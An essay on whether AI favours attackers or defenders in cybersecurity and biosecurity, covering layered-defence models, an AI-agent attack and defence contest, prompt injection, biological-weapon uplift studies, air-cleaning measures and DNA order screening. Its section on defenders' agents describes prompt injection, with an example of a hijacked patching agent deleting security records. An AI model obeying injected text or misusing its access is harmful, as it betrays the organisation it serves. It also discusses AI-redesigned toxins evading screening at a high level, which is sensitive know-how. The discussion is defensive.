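Suppliers are a likely source of shared weaknesses. Verizon found that outside companies played some part in 48 percent of breaches, a rise of 60 percent from the year before. Most of these breaches probably did not defeat every layer, but a malicious update from a trusted supplier can pass through many defenses because the organization has configured them to accept it. An organization can lower c by using different suppliers for different layers and making sure no single account controls all the layers. This costs more and makes the system harder to run.

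### Attackers who wear down defenses

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, drops another convenient assumption, that defenses stay as good as they were when attackers improve. In this model both sides invest in AI, a for the attacker and d for the defender, and the outcome is

odds of a breach = starting odds × h(a) ÷ (1 + δ(a) × d × s)

Here h is the extra strength AI gives to attacks, δ is the protection each unit of defensive AI provides, and s measures how much information about suspicious activity the defender can use. As the attacker invests more, h rises and δ falls. For instance, if a company buys an excellent detector, attackers work on evading it. The "adversarial discount" is the share of the defense's effectiveness that this work destroys.

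Bono then compares the effects of a small additional investment by each side. The ratio R is the increase in the chance of a breach from a little more attacking AI, divided by the decrease from a little more defensive AI. When R is below 1, the defender's additional investment has the larger effect. R differs from the offense-defense balance, which compares total spending. Before either side has invested, R = α ÷ (δ₀ × s), where α is the rate at which the attacker's first investment strengthens attacks and δ₀ is the starting value of δ.

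In a hypothetical case where α is 0.5 and δ₀ × s is 1, R starts at 0.5, so the defender's first unit does twice as much as the attacker's. Once the defender has invested one unit, R rises to 1 without erosion, because the defender's second unit adds less than the first. If the attacker's AI also erodes the defense, initially at a rate of 50 percent per unit, R is 1.5 instead. The additional 0.5 grows with the defender's investment, because attackers gain more by undermining a larger defense.

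Erosion would raise p in Lohn's formula. If p rose from 0.43 to 0.6, the chance of a breach with 25 layers and a million attempts would rise from 0.07 percent to 94 percent. The defender would then need 41 layers to get back below 0.1 percent. Lohn's reassuring result therefore depends on AI multiplying attempts without making each one much better.

Bono calls the discount structural, and argues that defenders who attack their own systems can shrink it but never eliminate it, because they still have to turn each discovery into a safe change. But Bono assumes that erosion happens and doesn't estimate how fast. The rate will also vary a lot between defenses. Attackers can learn to look ordinary to a system that watches for unusual behavior, but even with AI they can't exploit a flaw that a patch has removed. This is a good reason to remove weaknesses where possible instead of watching for people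 who use them.

Bono's main conclusion concerns organizations with many systems to protect. Suppose the staff who investigate alerts have a fixed capacity and divide it equally among ten systems. If R would be 0.5 for a single system, it is 5 when warnings from one system don't help protect the others. R stays at 0.5 if every warning is fully useful everywhere, so that a strange login to the email system also helps catch an intruder on the payroll server. If warnings are only half as useful elsewhere, R is about 0.9. AI could help apply warnings from one system to others, since it can compare far more records than a person can.

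Organizations could also share warnings, but Bono expects them to share too little, because each bears the burden of its own reports while the benefits go mostly to others. Bono argues this informally and does not prove it in the model. When attackers compromise a supplier, sharing can help customers catch what the intruders do next, but it can't stop the compromise from reaching them.

### A contest between AI agents

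The laboratory contest in *Cybersecurity AI* consisted of 23 matches of 15 minutes each, which Alias Robotics and several universities held in 2025. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team ran one agent to attack the other's machine and one to defend its own. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and ran on software that Alias Robotics develops. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent knew only its target's network address. Two teams per match gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defense.

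| Result | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one vulnerability | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept the opponent out | 15.2% |

The defenders looked much better than the attackers only when they didn't have to keep their services running. They often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. The attackers scored 28.3 percent and the defenders 23.9 percent, but there were so few matches that the true difference could be anything from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. Some of the defenders' successes in the last row were also against opponents who never found a way to attack.

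The 15-minute limit hurt both sides. Attackers seldom finished attacks that required several steps, and patient intruders would have more time. The defenders, however, avoided the delays of real patching, such as waiting for a manufacturer or a manager's approval. The contest is therefore better evidence of how hard attack and defense are for AI than of which side would win at a real company. Faster approvals may remove some of those delays, but the broken services suggest an organization would still have good reason to check an agent's work.

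### Defenders' AI agents as targets

Many of the remedies for slow patching and slow detection rely on AI agents, which attackers can also target. An agent that reads incoming mail, web pages or alerts may follow text that an attacker has written to look like an instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It doesn't require an ordinary software flaw, so auditing the agent's code will not prevent it.

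Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubt that anyone can fully prevent prompt injection with current models. In a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the agency's David C compared it with SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and badly designed sites ran them. Developers solved this by making the database treat whatever a visitor types as data rather than as commands. A language model has no such division, because it receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training and filters make a model less likely to obey the wrong text, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" and advises developers to limit the damage it can do.

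Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States reached similar conclusions in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They wrote that strong controls on what an agent reads can "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also warned that an agent under an attacker's control, like a disloyal employee, can use its legitimate access to copy data or disable defenses. In one of their examples, an agent that installs patches also deletes security records when someone without authority asks, because it has broad access to the company's machines.

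If an organization uses one model to judge the alerts from every layer, its layers share a weakness. Text that misleads the model at one layer could mislead it at every layer, which would raise c in the extended version of Lohn's formula. The agencies recommend overlapping controls, logs that agents cannot alter, and human approval when the stakes are high. They also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information. An organization that followed this advice strictly could not let agents patch its most important systems, so it would give up much of the speed that AI offers defenders.

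The organization can still limit what a misled agent can do. David C recommends ordinary software controls around the model, which work the same way whatever the model has read. One rule is that an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger would. The agent can still misunderstand the email, but it cannot open the payroll system. The rule makes the agent less useful, since it can no longer act on the email by itself.

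Attackers' agents have the same weakness. Maschmeyer suggests that defenders build systems to mislead intruding agents and waste their time, and test their own agents against the same kind of deception. It is unclear which side this weakness hurts more. Attackers can choose when to expose their agents to a defender's traps, while a defender's agent has to read whatever arrives. But defenders can limit their agents' permissions and require human checks, whereas a criminal has far less control once an agent goes wrong inside someone else's network.

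## Why pathogens are hard to defend against

Software defenders can change the thing that attackers target, as Mozilla did when it closed off a whole family of escapes from Firefox's sandbox. They can also wipe an infected server and restore it from a backup. Nobody can do either with the human body. Vaccines come closest to changing the target, because they prepare the immune system to recognize a particular pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other organism that causes disease). But they have to reach people one at a time, and a vaccine against one pathogen usually does little against an unrelated one.

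Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, concluded in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025) that biology currently favors attackers. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes the five asymmetries they identified. Four help attackers: pathogens spread faster than countermeasures, attacking costs less than defending, defenders face too many possible threats, and attackers can tolerate more failures. The fifth helps defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and the freedom to work openly.

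Defending against a pathogen appears to cost far more than making one. According to Turner, synthesizing a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions every year. At $500,000 and $5 billion, defenders would spend 10,000 times as much as the attacker. This overstates the gap, because the attacker's figure leaves out training, failed attempts and concealment, and much of the defenders' spending also protects people against natural outbreaks. But if a complete attack cost ten times as much, and half the defense budget counted as ordinary public health, defenders would still spend 500 times as much. The ratio is only a rough guide to the offense-defense balance, since nobody knows how likely the attack would be to succeed against that much defense.

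### Too many threats to remove one by one

Defenders against disease face more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants. An attacker needs only one of them and chooses when and where to use it. Firefox, by contrast, has a finite number of flaws, and each repair leaves fewer.

AI may increase the number of possible threats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on biological data generated a significantly modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. Similar tools also help researchers design treatments, but defenders who use them still have to decide which threats to prepare for.

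Garfinkel and Dafoe's four conditions for offensive-then-defensive scaling can be checked by treating each possible pathogen as a point on the attack surface. Gap exploitation holds, because an attacker can choose a pathogen that defenders have not prepared for. Aggregative success holds, because one pathogen is enough to do great harm, and an attacker who fails with every pathogen does no harm. Local defense superiority holds only in part. A good vaccine can stop an outbreak if enough people get it in time, but few vaccines protect everyone who receives them. Defensive saturation fails, because nobody could develop, manufacture and administer a countermeasure for every pathogen that might exist.

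More effort on both sides can eventually favor defenders in software, but it therefore may not do so with pathogens. The missing condition doesn't prove that attackers will keep their advantage, since the shift toward defenders can happen without it. The answer also depends on whether the points of attack are pathogens or the routes by which they spread between people. There are far fewer routes than possible pathogens, and defenders might be able to cover the routes with measures such as masks and clean air.

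### A race against doubling

Amodei expects much of the damage from a biological attack to come before any response, unless the response is extremely fast. Speed matters because cases can grow exponentially. If they double every 5 days, one case becomes 2^(t/5) cases after t days.

| Days since the first case | Cases |
|---|---|
| 25 | 32 |
| 50 | 1,024 |
| 75 | 32,768 |
| 100 | 1,048,576 |

The formula assumes that nobody takes precautions and that the spread doesn't slow as the disease runs out of people to infect. By day 165 it gives more cases than there are people on Earth, so it is useful only for the early part of an outbreak.

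The first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100, according to *The Defender's Advantage*, a newsletter post by aghuff. In the post's example, an unchecked disease would sweep the world before a vaccine that took 326 days arrived. A vaccine that took 100 days would arrive when there were about a million cases, and one that took 50 days when there were about a thousand, few enough for health workers to trace most of them individually.

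These figures count from the first infection, but vaccine developers can start only after someone has recognized the disease. If that takes 30 days, there are 64 cases by then, and a vaccine ready 100 days later arrives when there are 67 million cases instead of one million. Slowing the spread helps as much as speeding up the response. If precautions stretched the doubling time from 5 days to 10, there would be only about a thousand cases after 100 days.

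Even after a vaccine is developed, an outbreak can outgrow the supply, because factories make doses at a roughly steady rate while infections multiply. At 20 million doses a day, giving one dose to each of 8 billion people would take 400 days. A software company can copy a patch to a billion phones at almost no extra cost, but each person needs a new dose, much as each missile in Garfinkel and Dafoe's warship model needs a new interceptor. A dose can do more than an interceptor, though, because a person who cannot catch the disease also cannot pass it on. If doses are ready while there are only a thousand cases, vaccinating the people around each case may be enough to stop the outbreak.

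### What AI can and cannot speed up

Designing a vaccine can already be very quick. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published. Even a perfect design tool could have saved only those few days. Most of the rest of the year went into testing and manufacturing.

Some of the work of testing, making and delivering a vaccine takes time for physical reasons. In a trial, researchers have to give people the vaccine, wait for their immune systems to respond and watch for side effects. Manufacturers need equipment, ingredients and checks on each batch. Health workers then have to get the doses to people who are willing to take them. AI can help plan a trial, analyze its results or find a bottleneck in a factory. It may also pick better vaccine candidates so that fewer trials fail, but it can't make volunteers' immune systems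 respond sooner.

AI may save more time on drugs, which usually take much longer to design. Bengio and colleagues write that AI-generated designs often don't work as intended, but that testing them is still much faster than producing designs by hand. Models might eventually replace some of the laboratory tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, in which a model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. A model that did this reliably could save developers many experiments. Regulators would still want evidence from human volunteers before approving a new vaccine for billions of healthy people.

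Developing a vaccine quickly also helps less if the pathogen changes. Aghuff argues that a vaccine ready in 100 days could be decisive against a stable pathogen but much weaker against one that resembles influenza, which keeps changing the parts the immune system recognizes. Defenders may then have to update the vaccine and give everyone another dose, even if the attacker does nothing more.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI often favors offense in biology, because countermeasures are slow and many viruses still have no cure. It concludes that governments should restrict access to AI systems able to engineer biological weapons. Amodei likewise wants prevention to be the main line of defense until technology shifts the balance toward defenders. Both arguments are strong for the next few years. Whether the advantage is permanent depends on how quickly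 defenders with mature tools could complete the whole response, from the first case to the last necessary dose. No known law of biology rules out a vaccine in 50 days, but the COVID-19 vaccines took more than six times as long, even though they set records for speed.

### Mirror-image organisms

The hardest case for defenders is a *mirror organism*, which does not yet exist. Many biological molecules could come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of DNA and the same form of the building blocks of proteins. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

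In 2024, a group of prominent scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that these bacteria could evade the immune defenses that normally hold pathogens back. Amodei writes that the enzymes that break down biological material, in people and everywhere else in nature, might not work on mirror molecules. The bacteria could then multiply without anything to consume them and, in the worst case, crowd out all other life on Earth.

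Mirror bacteria would be the most extreme case of every asymmetry in biology that favors attackers. Drugs or vaccines that protected people would not protect crops, forests or the animals that people depend on, and defenders could hardly treat all of those. But scientists are very uncertain about how mirror bacteria would behave, and making one would be extremely difficult. According to the report that accompanied the 2024 warning, someone could plausibly make one "in the next one to few decades". Amodei thinks that AI far beyond the models of early 2026 might shorten that time considerably.

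The same difficulty gives defenders an opportunity they lack with natural diseases. As long as nobody has made a mirror bacterium, scientists can prevent the threat entirely by not doing the research that leads to one, as the warning recommended. An attacker would also have little to gain from a weapon that might destroy their own food supply.

### What makes a biological attack difficult

The doubling table starts with a working pathogen and a first infected person, so it leaves out most of an attacker's problems. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think novices would face major obstacles in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. An attacker also has to work in secret, without the colleagues and suppliers that an ordinary laboratory relies on. Turner warns that defenders' advantage in access to tools and knowledge could shrink as biotechnology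 becomes cheaper and AI spreads expertise.

Production is another barrier, especially for weapons that do not spread from person to person, because the attacker must make enough to reach every intended victim. Contagious pathogens lower this barrier because they multiply in the people they infect, which is a large part of why researchers worry more about them.

With pathogens, testing is harder for attackers than for defenders, the reverse of software. A hacker's AI can try an exploit on a private copy of a program and learn at once whether it works. Someone with a new pathogen cannot find out how it would spread among people without releasing it, while vaccine developers can openly recruit thousands of volunteers for trials. Attackers have less need to test known pathogens, whose effects are already on record, but defenders also know about these pathogens and may have drugs, vaccines or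 diagnostic tests ready.

The claim that attackers can withstand repeated failure fits hacking better than biology. A failed exploit may take a hacker a few seconds, while a failed experiment can take weeks, use up scarce materials, and may infect the person doing it or alert the police. Defenders can also survive some failures, because a released pathogen may infect nobody or cause an outbreak that health workers contain.

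Past attacks suggest that these barriers have been high. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with a nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. In 2001, someone who was apparently a biodefense researcher sent anthrax through the American mail. Amodei notes that neither attack used a contagious agent, which he attributes to a lack of ability even among these unusually capable people.

### How much AI helps beginners

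Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether beginners could follow such guidance in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants received no laboratory training except in safety.

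Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest effect. Pooling the results for all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. However, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

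Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's results are compatible with a doubling but make a tripling look unlikely, at least for beginners doing hands-on work with the models of that time.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that bad advice was partly to blame for the beginners' failures. Many people had taken the trial as proof that beginners fail because they lack *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes from practice. One task required participants to make some choices on a computer before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21 percent) went on to succeed.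 Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent.

The higher figure may not apply to everyone, because the people who chose correctly were perhaps also better at laboratory work. But it weakens the case that manual skill is a lasting barrier, especially since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Repeating the trial with current models could give quite a different result.

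Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, divide tacit knowledge by how long it takes to learn. Beginners can pick up basic manual techniques in days or weeks, as many students do every year. Learning to diagnose experimental failures that no manual covers takes years of practice. This second kind is the more serious barrier, and AI may be able to supply some of it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. However, the study tested written answers, and an AI adviser can only diagnose what a beginner notices and describes.

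If machines take over the laboratory work, beginners will need less skill of either kind. Turner also describes an exploratory test in which Sequitur Research examined how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* suggests that real laboratory work may also become possible to automate.

Experts may be a greater concern than beginners. GovAI points out that AI agents let experts test and refine far more designs than before, which a trial with novices cannot measure. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that the company considered risky (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Such research can have legitimate purposes, so the cases don't show how many scientists, if any, want to cause harm.

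### How many people would try

Few people want to start a pandemic. Amodei argues that those who do have rarely been able to, because ability and motive tend not to go together. Someone with a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. AI could give an expert's abilities to people who have the motive but would never have finished the training.

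An increase in the number of people able to carry out an attack could matter more than any change in the tools themselves. In a hypothetical case where 10,000 people are able, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in a given year, the world could expect one attempt every thousand years. If AI raised the number of able people to 10 million and each person's chance of trying stayed the same, the world could expect one attempt every year, even though the offense-defense balance for a single attack would be unchanged. Most of those attempts might fail, and safeguards on AI models or screening of DNA orders could stop some of them.

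Amodei takes particularly seriously the objection that people who could carry out such an attack might not want to. A pathogen may infect the person who releases it, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and the work could take months, which requires patience that most violent loners lack. Amodei expects that attacks would not follow as soon as they became widely possible, but calls these reasons "very flimsy protection" because ideological terrorists have shown plenty of patience and one person with a rare motive would be enough. Still, the reluctance is evidence about how often attacks will happen, and better AI does not obviously weaken it, since even perfect instructions would not make a pathogen easier to aim.

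In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005 percent or less and a quarter said 1 percent or more.

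The respondents' median forecast for the laboratory trial was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5 percent did. After learning the results, the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They expected a repeat of the trial to have a success rate of 7 percent with 2026 models and 11 percent with 2030 models. These forecasts are cautious, given that many of the earlier models' mistakes have already disappeared.

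Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the risk would change if a future trial found that AI increased the share of beginners completing the tasks fivefold, from 5 percent to 25 percent. The median estimate rose to 0.7 percent, only about twice the original figure. If half of the beginners succeeded, the estimate was 1.3 percent. The forecasters evidently saw laboratory skill as one barrier among several, and some of the risk they were estimating comes from accidents in laboratories whose staff already have that skill.

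## Defenses that work against any pathogen

The strongest argument that attackers' advantage in biology can end is that defenders can block the route a pathogen takes between people. A respiratory virus has to get from one person's lungs into another's, usually through the air, and a good filter catches it whether or not any scientist has seen it before. Defenders who use filters don't have to guess which pathogen an attacker will choose or wait for a vaccine.

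Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity program at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he accepted that protecting a population against a pathogen can cost at least 1,000 times as much as making it. But he thinks defense can still work, unlike defense against nuclear missiles, which for decades would have gotten through however much the defender spent. He imagines ten people in ten connected boxes. An attacker who can infect the first person may well kill that person, but the defender can build walls to protect the other nine.

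His written plan, *The four pillars*, starts from the fact that a pathogen must enter the body to cause harm and has only a few ways in. Breathing is the hardest route to block, because lungs have a huge surface and nobody can stop breathing for long. Wealthy countries have nearly eliminated diseases that spread through water, but they still have respiratory pandemics. Defenders could never prepare for every pathogen, but they might still reach defensive saturation by covering these few routes.

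The plan calls for respirators, protected buildings, early detection, and drugs or vaccines against the specific threat. Snyder-Beattie wants the first three mainly to allow time to develop the drugs or vaccines.

### Respirators

An *elastomeric respirator* is a reusable mask, usually of silicone or rubber, that seals against the face. Air can reach the wearer only through filters, whose fibers trap particles. The mask's *protection factor* is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside, so a factor of 100 means that 1 percent gets through. *The four pillars* gives these estimates:

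| Type of mask | Protection factor | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | under 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 |
| Respirator with a powered fan | about 10,000 | $600–2,500 |

If an infected person and a healthy one both wear masks that reduce particles by a factor of 100, the healthy person inhales a ten-thousandth of the usual number. Snyder-Beattie thinks that would stop even measles. The masks must also filter exhaled air, though, and some respirators have a valve that lets it out unfiltered.

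Masks also have to stay on. Suppose someone spends twenty hours in contaminated air wearing a mask that cuts the inhaled dose by a factor of 100, but takes it off for one of those hours. They inhale 5 percent of the unmasked dose in that hour and about 1 percent in the other nineteen, so the effective factor is only about 17. A mask with a factor of 1,000 would raise it only to about 20, so a safe place to eat and sleep can matter more than a better mask.

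Snyder-Beattie relies on studies estimating that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to leave home in a catastrophe to keep power, water and hospitals running. Buying 40 million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. He is fairly confident that mass production could cut the price to $10. At that price, respirators for all 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year if they lasted 20 years in storage. For comparison, he puts US spending on missile defense at about $10 billion a year.

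These numbers come from an advocate. The $10 price is a forecast, and Snyder-Beattie wants more tests of the 20-year shelf life. He also concedes that health workers dislike these masks, which are hard to talk through, and that a beard can break the seal.

### Cleaning the air

People can't wear respirators all the time, so defenders also need clean air indoors. An air cleaner's fan draws air through a filter and returns it to the room. Ultraviolet light damages pathogens so that they can no longer infect anyone. In Complex Systems' *Killing viruses with light, with Jacob Swett*, the founder of the research group Blueprint Biosecurity points out that water companies have long disinfected drinking water with ultraviolet light, while people have done much less to apply it to air.

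Conventional germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers put them inside air ducts or aim them at the upper part of a room. *Far-UVC* lamps produce a shorter wavelength that mostly stops in the outermost layer of skin, so they could light a whole room with people in it. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, an analysis by the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, estimates that germicidal light of all kinds can reduce the spread of airborne pathogens by 30 to 75 percent. The group found the safety, cost and real-world performance of the different systems still uncertain, and preferred to support germicidal light in general rather than far-UVC alone. Snyder-Beattie acknowledges that few buildings have ultraviolet lamps today.

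For an emergency, Snyder-Beattie suggests filling rooms with an invisible vapor of triethylene glycol, a chemical the gas industry already uses in large amounts. Experiments in military barracks in the 1940s found that such vapors could cut airborne pathogens by a factor of about 10,000. He calls this close to a best case and expects a reduction of about 30-fold in ordinary buildings, because fresh air keeps carrying the vapor away. He considers the vapor very safe but wants more research on breathing it for long periods.

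### Getting the reproduction number below 1

Defenders don't have to block every infection. The *reproduction number* is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. If it is above 1 an outbreak grows, and if it is below 1 the outbreak shrinks. When three independent measures block shares e₁, e₂ and e₃ of transmission, the reproduction number falls from R to

R × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × (1 − e₃)

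Suppose R is 6 and each measure halves transmission. The table starts with 100 cases and shows how many new ones appear in the fifth round of infection.

| Measures | Reproduction number | New cases in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 777,600 |
| One | 3 | 24,300 |
| Two | 1.5 | 759 |
| Three | 0.75 | 24 |

With all three measures, the 100 original cases lead to only about 300 more before the outbreak dies out. With two, the outbreak keeps growing, but slowly enough to give vaccine developers much more time. An attacker could respond with a more contagious pathogen, but defenders can keep up with fairly little extra effort. If R were 18 instead of 6, two more halvings would bring it down to 0.56.

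Real measures are often less independent than this. If ventilation replaces the air in a room twice an hour, adding a filter that cleans air at the same rate would halve the virus concentration, and so would adding an ultraviolet lamp of equal strength. But adding both only triples the removal rate, so a third of the virus remains instead of a quarter. If masks then halve transmission again, the reproduction number is 6 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1, and the outbreak no longer shrinks.

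Gaps in coverage weaken protection even more. If half of all infections happen at home, and the three measures work only in public buildings, the reproduction number falls from 6 to about 3.4. Perfect protection in public would still leave it at 3.

Partial adoption has a similar effect. Suppose 60 percent of people wear nearly perfect respirators whenever they might infect someone or become infected. The other 40 percent still infect one another, so the reproduction number falls from 6 to 2.4. Respirators alone would stop this outbreak only if more than 83 percent of people wore them. If the people who refuse respirators mostly meet each other, the reproduction number among them stays closer to 6.

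Combining masks with clean air improves the chance of containing the outbreak. Germicidal light that cut transmission by 30 percent would lower the reproduction number from 2.4 to about 1.7, and light that cut it by 75 percent would lower it to 0.6. The Founders Pledge estimate is too uncertain to show whether this outbreak would grow or shrink.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes such a combination in *d/acc* (2025). In his imagined pandemic of 2042, filtered air has already slowed the virus. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when a pocket device detects the virus and stay home if they test positive, and the pandemic is over in two months. These numbers are plausible. If the precautions worked almost perfectly for the people who took them, the outbreak would shrink as long as clean air had brought the reproduction number below 2.5.

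### Screening orders for DNA

Defenders can also make it harder to build a pathogen. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and many of these companies check what they are selling and to whom. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes the usual way of checking an order, in which software compares it with a database and flags it if the closest match is a sequence from a known dangerous organism.

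Suspicious DNA orders seem very rare. Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, has referred fewer than five to the police in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). Twist's head of biosecurity, James Diggans, infers that the number of people trying to misuse DNA may be close to zero. But the low count could also mean that attackers avoid companies that screen orders, or get past the screening unnoticed.

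In October 2025, *Science* published a study by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues on whether AI could help dangerous DNA orders get past screening software. The researchers used freely available tools to redesign 72 hazardous proteins, changing their sequences while trying to preserve the structures that make them work. They ran more than 70,000 variants through four screening programs, without making any of the proteins. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one program flagged only about 23 percent of the variants.

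Most of the software makers then updated their programs, and the average detection rate rose to 72 percent. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the rate reached 97 percent for the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to keep working. The higher figure matters more because a toxin that no longer works is harmless, but it depends on the predictions being right.

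Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares the discovery to a zero-day. The researchers followed a procedure from software security and worked confidentially with the companies on a fix before publishing. Like a patch, a single update could protect every supplier that used the program. But the update only helped the software recognize more of the possible designs, rather than removing the flaw for good as a patch does, so a better design tool might produce working proteins that it still doesn't recognize.

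That doesn't seem to have happened yet. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) gave the updated programs a harder test. Two of the four did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The paper also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to escape the updated programs without stopping the protein from working. If future design tools can, the existing programs will become ineffective. Researchers are therefore developing software that predicts what a sequence does, but none of it is ready for use.

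Snyder-Beattie expects AI to favor defenders in this kind of contest, because checking whether something is dangerous should be easier than designing it. This is plausible when both sides have equally good models. The attacker also needs a laboratory to find out whether a design works. But the screener may see only part of what the attacker is building, and can't delay thousands of legitimate orders while deciding.

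### Suppliers that do not screen

An attacker can avoid good screening software by buying from a company that doesn't use it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without advertising it, but companies that don't screen can charge less and deliver sooner. A stated screening policy doesn't guarantee effective screening either. In a test the paper cites, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material they should have questioned.

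Partial coverage is less useful for order screening than for masks, because attackers, unlike viruses, can look for gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. If 80 percent of suppliers screened orders and nine in ten of those recognized dangerous ones, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would still succeed 28 percent of the time, and one who knew which suppliers to avoid would succeed every time. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep attackers from finding out which companies might let an order through.

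Governments are beginning to require screening. Under a US policy of November 5, 2026, scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check both orders and customers. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that American biosecurity experts have criticized the policy for not covering privately funded scientists or machines already in laboratories. They also say the agency in charge may not get enough money to enforce it. There are also ways to make a dangerous pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA.

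NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* recommends that Congress extend the rules to everyone in the United States. Even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, as Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. The European Union and New Zealand have proposed binding rules, while Britain relies on voluntary guidance.

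### Controlling access to data and models

Some biological information would help attackers so much that researchers prefer not to publish it openly. Under *managed access*, someone checks who is asking and why before sharing it. Wittmann and colleagues used managed access for the sensitive data and software from the *Science* study. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides which applicants have a legitimate need.

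Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes an August 2026 RAND report that proposes nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks. Most biological data would stay open, but only legitimate scientists could use the datasets most easily misused. Restricting access could slow medical research, and it wouldn't affect data that people have already downloaded.

AI companies restrict some models in a similar way. Anthropic leaves certain biological research abilities out of the general release of its most capable model, according to Axios. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, to organizations it has vetted.

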